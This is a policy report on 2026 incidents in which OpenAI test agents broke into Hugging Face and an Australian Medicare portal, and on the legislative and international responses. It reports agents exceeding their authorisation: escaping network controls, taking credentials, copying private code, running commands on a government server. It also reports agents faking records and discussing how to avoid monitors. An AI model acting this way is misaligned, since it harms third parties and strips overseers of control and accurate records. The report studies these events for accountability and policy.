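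Finally, some saw a fairly routine lesson for computer security. Thickstun noted that the abilities that let models attack also let them analyze threats and build defenses. Dubach cautioned in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". Willison considered the breach the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

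Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and contain the attack, which supports this view. But better defenses at Hugging Face would not have helped OpenAI see what its agents were doing, and researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) thought security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

Each account points to a different remedy.

| Account | Who is mainly responsible | What should change |
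|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | All leading developers, and governments that let them continue | Slow or stop work on more capable models, probably by international agreement |
| Negligence | OpenAI | Compulsory incident reports, outside audits of testing, liability to victims |
| Publicity | OpenAI's executives | Independent checks before anyone acts on a company's version of events |
| Routine security | Anyone running online services, and AI companies whose safeguards block defenders | Faster repairs and wider access to capable models for defense |

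The first two accounts fit the evidence best, and they are compatible. OpenAI was careless with agents it could not reliably control. The remedies are harder to combine, because politicians can take up only a few at a time. The day after OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress proposed a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI could already do that but didn't know it needed to. The bill's other main requirement, that companies report safety incidents, so comes closer to addressing what went wrong.

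Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from OpenAI. It chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, gave them six days on its premises and could remove non-public information from their report. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their edits, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI's account of its missed warnings is probably reliable, since it had no obvious reason to invent them, but an outsider would have more trouble checking whether it left anything out.

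### Whether "rogue" lets the company off

Klonick argues that talk of machines too powerful to contain draws attention away from a company that cut corners. Some people who replied to Newton online thought that a program has no intentions, so any intention must come from the person who wrote the prompt. On this view, calling the agents "rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for its own test.

Politicians do not seem to think the word "rogue" excuses developers. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the shutdown bill, said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", and the bill would fine their developers up to $20 million a day. Newton likewise argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them.

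The objection is stronger in criminal law, because a hacking conviction generally requires intent and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known what the agents were doing. The more independently the agents acted, the harder it would be to convict anyone. But in a civil suit for negligence, evidence that the agents were hard to control might help the victim, particularly if OpenAI had seen the warnings.

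OpenAI's choice of words may also have affected what it disclosed. It classed the wiki episode as "misalignment", meaning that a model had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. If it had thought of the episode as damage to somebody else's website, it would first have asked whether to tell the owner.

### If nobody could have confessed

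By July 23 OpenAI had shut down the research model and locked away its weights. If the weights had been public, this would have been impossible. Critics would also have had no company's test to blame, and might have blamed the developer that published the model instead.

Within a week of OpenAI's admission, Nvidia announced an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to share open tools for cyber defense, citing the kind of trouble Hugging Face had had with commercial models. Newton regarded the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort. If the attackers had been running on GLM-5.2 too, the breach might have become an argument against open models, and the alliance would have had to defend the model used in the attack.

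If the agents had had no owner to admit responsibility, their motive would probably have stayed unknown. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face had only a record of the agents' actions, which included stealing credentials and copying private code. Anyone would reasonably have concluded from that record that a thief or a spy was responsible. Even OpenAI, which had the transcripts, gave an incomplete account of the motive at first.

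Anyone presenting either invented outbreak as a warning about AI would first have to show that it wasn't ordinary crime. The wiki's clues would be of limited use, because self-sustaining agents spread across hijacked devices would not share one cloud provider and would have no reason to name themselves after a company.

If people suspected a state, attention would probably shift from how companies test their agents to sanctions and retaliation. A patient, skilled attack that copies private code looks a lot like espionage, and if the agents ran on a Chinese model, some people would suspect China, although anyone can download such a model. The accused government would deny involvement, as Russia and North Korea did after the 2017 attacks, and if nobody had ordered the attack, the denial would be true but almost impossible to prove. A government that had launched the agents on purpose could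 claim that they had escaped from a test, which has been a believable excuse since July 2026.

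## What US lawmakers and regulators did after the 2026 incidents

By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response, though members had written several serious bills. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was questioning AI companies under its existing powers. The most forceful federal action against an AI developer that year came in June, before the breach.

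| Date in 2026 | Action | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January | California's SB 53 takes effect | Binding rule |
| Early June | Executive order on testing advanced models | Voluntary program |
| June | Export controls take two Anthropic models offline | Binding order, lifted after two weeks |
| July | Illinois governor signs SB 315 | Binding rule from 2027 |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Proposals |
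| September 14 | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Statement |
| Mid-October | FTC confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | Investigation |
| November 18 | Report for California's governor backs emergency shutdown orders | Proposal |
| December 2–3 | SAFE AI Act draft and MONITOR Act | Proposals |
| December 7 | California senators introduce AI safety bills | Proposals |

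### The rules before the breach

Attitudes to AI in Washington began to change in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. In early June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to protect their networks against AI-assisted attacks and to set up a classified process for testing new models. Developers could choose to give the government access 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out its use to create a compulsory licensing system, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

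Officials acted more forcefully than the order suggested they would. Later that week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, the government put export controls on both models. Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had improved the safeguards. OpenAI said officials had also asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol.

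OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol widely on July 9. On the same day, an agent in OpenAI's hacking test got past the company's network controls. Officials had focused on what customers could do with a model, and nobody in government was checking how the company used its models internally.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this an enormous blind spot in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). She pointed out that the public knew about the breach only because both companies chose to disclose it. No policy on the most advanced models would have required them to tell even a government agency. Toner suggested repeating the pre-release tests every few months on the best models a company was using internally. In the longer run, regulators might work inside AI companies, as bank examiners already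 do at large banks.

California's SB 53 does require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents faked records and discussed how to avoid monitors, so this duty arguably applied, which would make Toner's claim slightly too strong. The reports are confidential, though, so filing one would not have informed the public.

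The same definition probably wouldn't cover the quiet outbreak, since petty fraud injures nobody. Nobody dies in the disruptive outbreak, so the duty might apply only if a patient got worse while waiting for an operation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also defines an incident mostly by actual harm. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed it in July, but legislators had almost certainly passed it before the breach, because their regular session ends in May.

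### From July to the midterm elections

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, representatives introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, was much broader and covered audits, incident reports and emergency powers.

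Congress then went on its summer break. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, noted that the Senate was still away on September 4, when Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. Interest revived in mid-September, after new warnings about AI. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

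House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, judged that none of the pending bills would pass that year.

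Much of the dispute was about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. The June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework on offer, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the override made it worse than nothing. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override in July, but many Democrats still rejected the bill because of the override. A draft Senate negotiators were discussing in September also overrode state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

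AI companies also tried to influence the outcome. On October 16 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. That is plausible, because the government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June without first going to court. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

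### The FTC and the president

The FTC could act without waiting for Congress. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had begun investigating possible consumer protection violations in the summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

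The FTC was using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits cases where a company delivers less safety than it promised, but it works poorly when an agent harms someone who is not a customer. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can obtain an order that binds the company for many years. Such an order could become the first lasting federal rule to come out of the incidents.

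Trump's statements do not clearly respond to the incidents. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg (2026) reported.

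The administration's actions were more consistent than these remarks. In December, Transformer still described the administration's practice as amounting to approval before release, although the executive order had disclaimed this.

### The three main federal bills

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three leading proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

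| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Status | Revised in November | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft, December 2 |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release | Binding standards before internal or public use |
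| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | Maloy |

The MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases, since a developer would need permission to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act covers more of what happens before release. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

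The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Trump signed it in February 2027, those measures would begin in August 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave its new regulator 180 days to write three main sets of rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

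### What the bills would do about an escaped agent

The July FRONTIER Act made loss of control a reportable incident even if no one was hurt. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, which California's definition did not clearly cover. The bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who defied such an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million or ten years in prison, according to PRIA's bill summary, *HR9925*.

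The SAFE AI Act would give victims the most direct remedy, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under the act, Hugging Face would not have had to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. A hospital harmed in the disruptive outbreak could in principle sue the developer of the model the agents ran on. But it would first have to identify the model, and it might never collect any money if the developer was in China.

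These powers mostly depend on the developer still being able to control its model, as OpenAI could. Neither they nor the AI Kill Switch Act would stop 5,000 agents already running on hijacked devices, so the term "kill switch" may give people false reassurance about an actual outbreak.

### Did the incidents cause the bills?

The FRONTIER Act was mostly written before OpenAI's admission on July 21. Its sponsors published the first draft in early June and, according to *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Trahan's office, spent seven weeks reworking it. The file name of their summary is dated July 21, and the printed text of the FRONTIER Act (2026) is stamped 10:56 the next morning, which left little time to add anything. The bill's four kinds of reportable incident also closely follow the list in SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, but omit some of that law's conditions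 about injury.

The breach may have helped the bill's reception. Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now, one of the supporters Trahan's office quoted, cited "OpenAI/Hugging Face" as a reason for urgency.

Sponsors of the later bills did refer to the incidents. Sara Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Don Beyer cited both recent incidents and experts' warnings, while Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, mentioned neither. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) began with the experts' warnings and then described "rogue collusive AI agents" as a sign of what was coming.

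Politicians cite whatever is in the news, so these statements are fairly weak evidence. The contents of the bills may be better evidence, as they were with the password laws that followed Mirai. Requiring approval before release is a natural response to Mythos, a model that officials feared human hackers would use. Limits on the growth of capabilities address a different fear, that AI would soon build its own successors and escape human control. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) traced the November peak of that fear to a report on how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own work.

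The provisions that best fit the breach are therefore liability to third parties and testing before internal use. Even their link to the breach is ambiguous, because a company's attempt to automate AI research would also happen internally. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini in July that the breach might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. That seems right. Without the breach, Obernolte and Trahan would probably have introduced their bill that same week, and the SAFE AI Act might have said less about what companies do before a release.

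### Emergency plans that already existed

Officials could draw on *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published in 2025 by RAND, a policy research institute. It divided the response into detecting a loss of control, warning people who could act, and containing the system. It called for a shared definition of loss of control and for companies and governments to agree on plans before a crisis.

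In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also told the government's cybersecurity agency to add AI to its instructions for handling cyber incidents. This helps prepare for a hacked or malfunctioning AI system, but it does not settle who would lead the response to agents that nobody owns.

Lawmakers have made most progress on passing on warnings, but their deadlines are long for a spreading population. Suppose a developer finds 100 escaped agents whose number doubles every three days. After New York's 72 hours there would be 200, and after California's 15 days:

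100 × 2^(15 ÷ 3) = 3,200

California requires notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but fraud by AI agents might not meet that threshold.

The containment proposals are mainly orders to developers. Michael Vermeer, also at RAND, considered in 2025 what could be done about an AI that had already spread around the world. The options included shutting down the internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, and releasing specialized AI to hunt it. None looked dependable, and the first two would do enormous damage. The federal government could plan for measures between ordering a company to act and shutting down the internet, for example by deciding which agency would call hosting companies and who would pay to clean infected devices. It appears to have published no such plan.

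### Agenda space or change

So far, the incidents have mainly drawn lawmakers' and regulators' attention to the issue. The Transportation Security Administration could act quickly after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown because it already had the authority to do so, but no agency had similar authority over AI testing inside companies. The government had used export controls against Anthropic in June, but it is not known to have used them against OpenAI after the breach. OpenAI had already shut down the research model on its own, which made such an order less urgent.

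In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and a proposal by July 23, but the politics were unfavorable. An election was approaching, the parties were divided over state laws, and the president opposed "robust regulation". The public had also suffered nothing like a gasoline shortage. In November the statistician Nate Silver guessed, with medium confidence, that it would take about one major AI disruption to banking or aviation for public opinion to shift very rapidly.

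The content of the proposals has changed, which matters more than the number of bills. In June the leading House draft would have overridden state laws for three years. By December none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws, and one would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only a month before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any bill it hasn't passed lapses. The act therefore makes more sense as an opening position for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. To pass it, they will still need some Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

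California may act first. The November report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent monitors inside AI companies and the power to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working on it in January. On December 7, state senators introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

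If a real outbreak came in 2027, legislators would have detailed bills ready, which they lacked after the Morris worm. They would be tempted to pass one quickly, but the developers it regulated might have no control over the agents causing the outbreak.

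## The Australian Medicare breach and cooperation between countries

Australia's government announced new AI rules less than two months after it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its health data portals. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, the government promised an AI safety regulator that could "enforce significant penalties". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. Because an American company's agent broke into a foreign government's system, the case also bears on what countries owe each other when an AI agent does harm across a border.

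### A search for spending figures

In June OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI intended the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take", according to the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

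Early on June 19 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read program files and settings, retrieved public and non-public data, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

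OpenAI's statement covered incidents at four Australian bodies, but only the Medicare incident was clearly a break-in. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used credentials that the bureau's public mapping tool supplies to browsers, and retrieved configuration files and logs as well as statistics. Agents queried a Victorian health agency's system using an exposed access key they had found. The data they took from the Institute of Health and Welfare seems to have been public already.

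### Ninety-two days

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face incident. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email. Counting from the breach:

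54 days to find it + 29 days to report it + 9 days inside the government = 92 days

Albanese made the breach public later in September, while attending the UN General Assembly in New York, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving a warning. He now thought it better to warn people with partial information. The warning was still inaccurate after the extra month. The September 10 email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement said the model had retrieved some. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's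 email.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government. Agencies had tested their procedures, which were not designed for an incident like this one, against malicious hackers. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one faulty website.

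### What Australia plans to do

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but several of them only ask officials to consider something.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties | Announced, with legislation planned for 2027 |
| Compulsory incident reports | Review said "consider"; ministers say the regulator would punish slow reporting |
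| Independent checks of models | Announced, with the AI Safety Institute to carry them out |
| Legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses | Officials are to explore options |
| Criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model | Officials are to consider options |

This is a strong response to an incident that hurt nobody. The government was already preparing national AI standards, so ministers could add new duties to them, much as Kingdon's account would predict. Ministers were also dealing with a foreign culprit that admitted what it had done, and they had no leading Australian AI developer to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting.

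Australia has limited influence over such companies, though. The review recommended encouraging them to set up research and safety work in the country, partly to gain leverage, but a government trying to attract AI developers may find it harder to fine them.

### Who is legally responsible

OpenAI built the model, chose the task and ran the computers, so it was clearly responsible in the ordinary sense. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because Australia's main hacking offences generally require someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorized. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

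The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would avoid the problem of intent. It would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

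Liability for an outbreak would depend largely on what counts as a reasonable step. The developer of an open-weight model might have tested it carefully, published it and had no contact with whoever launched the agents. A court could decide that publishing the weights was unreasonable, but it could just as well blame the person who launched the first agent. Australia could probably collect a fine from a company with customers there, but it would have much more trouble with a foreign hobbyist, as the United States did with the author of ILOVEYOU.

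### Whether the United States owed Australia a warning

A country is not normally responsible for what a private company does. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a country is responsible for its own agencies and for people acting on its instructions or under its control. There is no sign that the US government had any part in OpenAI's test.

A country can still be at fault for staying silent about a danger it knows of. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible when mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a similar but voluntary norm that states should not knowingly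 let others use their territory for computer attacks.

Both rules depend on what a government knows, and the US government is not known to have learned of the Medicare breach before Australia did. No federal law required OpenAI to report the breach. A treaty that obliged countries to warn each other would therefore achieve little unless each country first required its own companies to report such breaches to its government.

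In an outbreak, the developer's home country might know no more than anyone else. The countries where the agents were running would matter more. Once another government had told them which machines were attacking it, those countries could no longer claim not to know, though international law is unclear about how hard they would then have to try to stop the attack.

### Telling an accident from an attack

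If Services Australia had found the break-in by itself in June, it would, like Hugging Face, have had a record of what the intruder did but not why. The harmless explanation, a question about skin medicines, was in OpenAI's files.

A victim would therefore usually need the developer's help to recognize an accident. The most useful evidence would be the original task and the agent's written reasoning, delivered before the developer had much time to alter them. The pattern of victims can also help, because a government is unlikely to order an attack on its own sites. According to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026), it emerged days after Albanese's disclosure that AI agents had also hacked US government websites. But NotPetya spread back into Russia, so damage at home does not prove that an attack was an accident.

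Trust between the two governments also mattered. Australia and the United States are close allies that share intelligence, and Albanese could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, Australian officials would probably have been much slower to believe the same account backed by the same evidence.

### Channels between governments

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

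Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. In 2024, both governments did put in writing a narrower understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a written text, the broader promise is easier to deny and lower-level officials have nothing to work from.

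On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Australia, so a promise to disclose incidents could apply to a case like the Medicare breach. But the group works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. According to Business Quarter (2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. This could delay rules in Britain if the talks are slow.

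### When past shocks led to agreements

Four well-known shocks had very different results.

| Shock | Harm across borders | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | Clear | Voluntary international safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, reported 1985 | Worldwide danger | Strongly suspected | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | Clear | Two treaties within five months |
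| COVID-19, from 2020 | Worldwide | Origin disputed | Pandemic treaty adopted in 2025, without the United States |

The United States could fix the faults behind Three Mile Island by changing its own rules, but no country could protect itself alone from an accident like Chernobyl. The Soviet Union admitted that accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation, and no treaty at the time obliged it to warn its neighbors. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts trusted by both sides in the Cold War and voluntary guidelines on warnings and emergency help. Governments adopted treaties on both subjects in September 1986.

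Preparation mattered for the ozone layer too. Chemists warned in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs could damage it, and industry resisted limits for about a decade. By 1987 a UN agency had talks under way, and DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support limits because it expected to sell substitutes. COVID-19 did far more harm, and the World Health Organization already existed, but countries competed for vaccines, and the United States and China argued over where the virus came from. The pandemic treaty that followed took more than three years to negotiate and has no direct means of enforcement.

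These cases suggest that agreement is more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments and companies would gain from acting, and a solution and a body to negotiate it are ready. They do not show that each condition is necessary. Scientists had not settled what caused the ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The 2011 Fukushima accident had a clear cause and the same agency to handle it, but it led only to a nonbinding plan, perhaps because the main treaties already existed. Governments also agreed on treaties for Antarctica and outer space without any disaster. Because the cases are few and famous, it is easy to pick out conditions afterwards that fit the successes.

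The Medicare breach meets some of these conditions. OpenAI admitted the cause, and the harm, though slight, crossed a border. Compulsory notice is a simple remedy that the two companies at the inquiry accept. However, no international body for AI has the standing that the nuclear agency had in 1986, and the US president opposes "robust regulation" of an industry his country leads. Albanese has called for global standards, but a smaller step, such as a list of officials whom developers must contact in each country, seems more achievable than a treaty. Such a list would at least have kept OpenAI from sending its warning to a public inbox.

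### An outbreak in thirty countries

Suppose the 5,000 agents of the disruptive outbreak were spread evenly over machines in thirty countries, about 167 in each. If 29 countries removed every agent and one did nothing, 167 would remain. If those could spread abroad again and doubled every three days, then after 15 days there would be:

167 × 2^(15 ÷ 3) = about 5,300

One uncooperative country could therefore undo the work of the others in about two weeks, unless those others had also made their machines harder to break into. This gives every government a reason to want all the others to cooperate, even its rivals.

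The harm would cross borders, but the cause would be much less clear than in the Medicare case, since nobody knows who launched the first agent. Most of the thirty governments would be hosting agents as well as suffering from them. That might make accusations harder to sustain, because a country that blamed a neighbor for attacks from the neighbor's machines would face the same complaint about its own.

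### Shared danger and suspicion

The hopeful view is that countries would cooperate because self-sustaining agents would threaten every government without benefiting any. Rivals have cooperated against shared dangers before. The Soviet Union joined the nuclear treaties during the Cold War, and Chinese authorities quickly helped the Conficker Working Group block the worm's addresses without a treaty. Exchanging lists of infected machines would take little effort and not require either side to give up a weapon or slow its research.

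Suspicion could prevent even this much cooperation. A government that reported an escaped agent would reveal how capable its country's models were and which flaws they could exploit. A rival might suspect that the escape was deliberate, or use the offer of help to examine the reporting government's networks. A channel also fails if the other side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

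Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favor an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means for countries to halt dangerous AI work together if they decide to. They also consider a world in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and warn that it would be stable only if each country could see what the others were doing. An outbreak would be especially dangerous in that world, because if rogue agents damaged a country's data center, its government could easily mistake the damage for the sabotage a rival had threatened.

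The hopeful view seems stronger for clean-up and warnings, which help a country whatever its rival intends, than for limits on developing AI, because a country that kept to them while its rival cheated could fall behind. Even for clean-up, it would matter a great deal whether governments had already exchanged contacts and reported a few minor incidents to each other, because that would give them some basis for believing a report of a serious one. If the first message through the US-China channel concerned an agent already in the computers of a Chinese hospital or an American power company, officials would have to judge within hours whether to trust the message.

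## Whether governments could cut off computing power, payments and open weights

Self-sustaining agents need computers to run on, a copy of a model's weights and, unless they steal everything else, a way to pay. Governments could try to restrict any of these. Judging a restriction requires knowing who controls access, what legal power the government already has, whom it would burden, who would object and how much the agents already running would lose. Legislators in a hurry could easily overlook the effect on agents already running.

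### Identity checks on rented computing

Hosting companies control access to rented computers and can close an account quickly. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, estimated that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had about two-thirds of a roughly $180 billion cloud market. But to shut out rogue agents, a host first has to know which accounts belong to them.

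A know-your-customer rule requires a business to verify who its customers are, and banks have been subject to such rules for decades. In January 2021, after the discovery of the SolarWinds spying operation, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose one for companies that rent out computing power. Industry objections stalled the work, and the department did not publish a full proposal until January 29, 2024. By then President Biden had ordered that the proposal also cover records on foreigners who trained large AI models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024).

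The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require U.S. cloud hosts to identify their foreign customers. Before opening an account, even for a free trial, a host would have to find out whether the customer was American. Verified Americans would face no further requirements. Foreign customers would have to provide a name, address, phone number, email address and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet. The host would have to verify their identity, log the internet addresses they connected from, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. It would also have to make foreign resellers of its services do the same.

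An agent has no legal name or home address, so it would have to use somebody else's. Criminals sell stolen identities cheaply, and an American one would be especially useful because of the exemption. The checks would probably do more to slow agents down than to keep them out.

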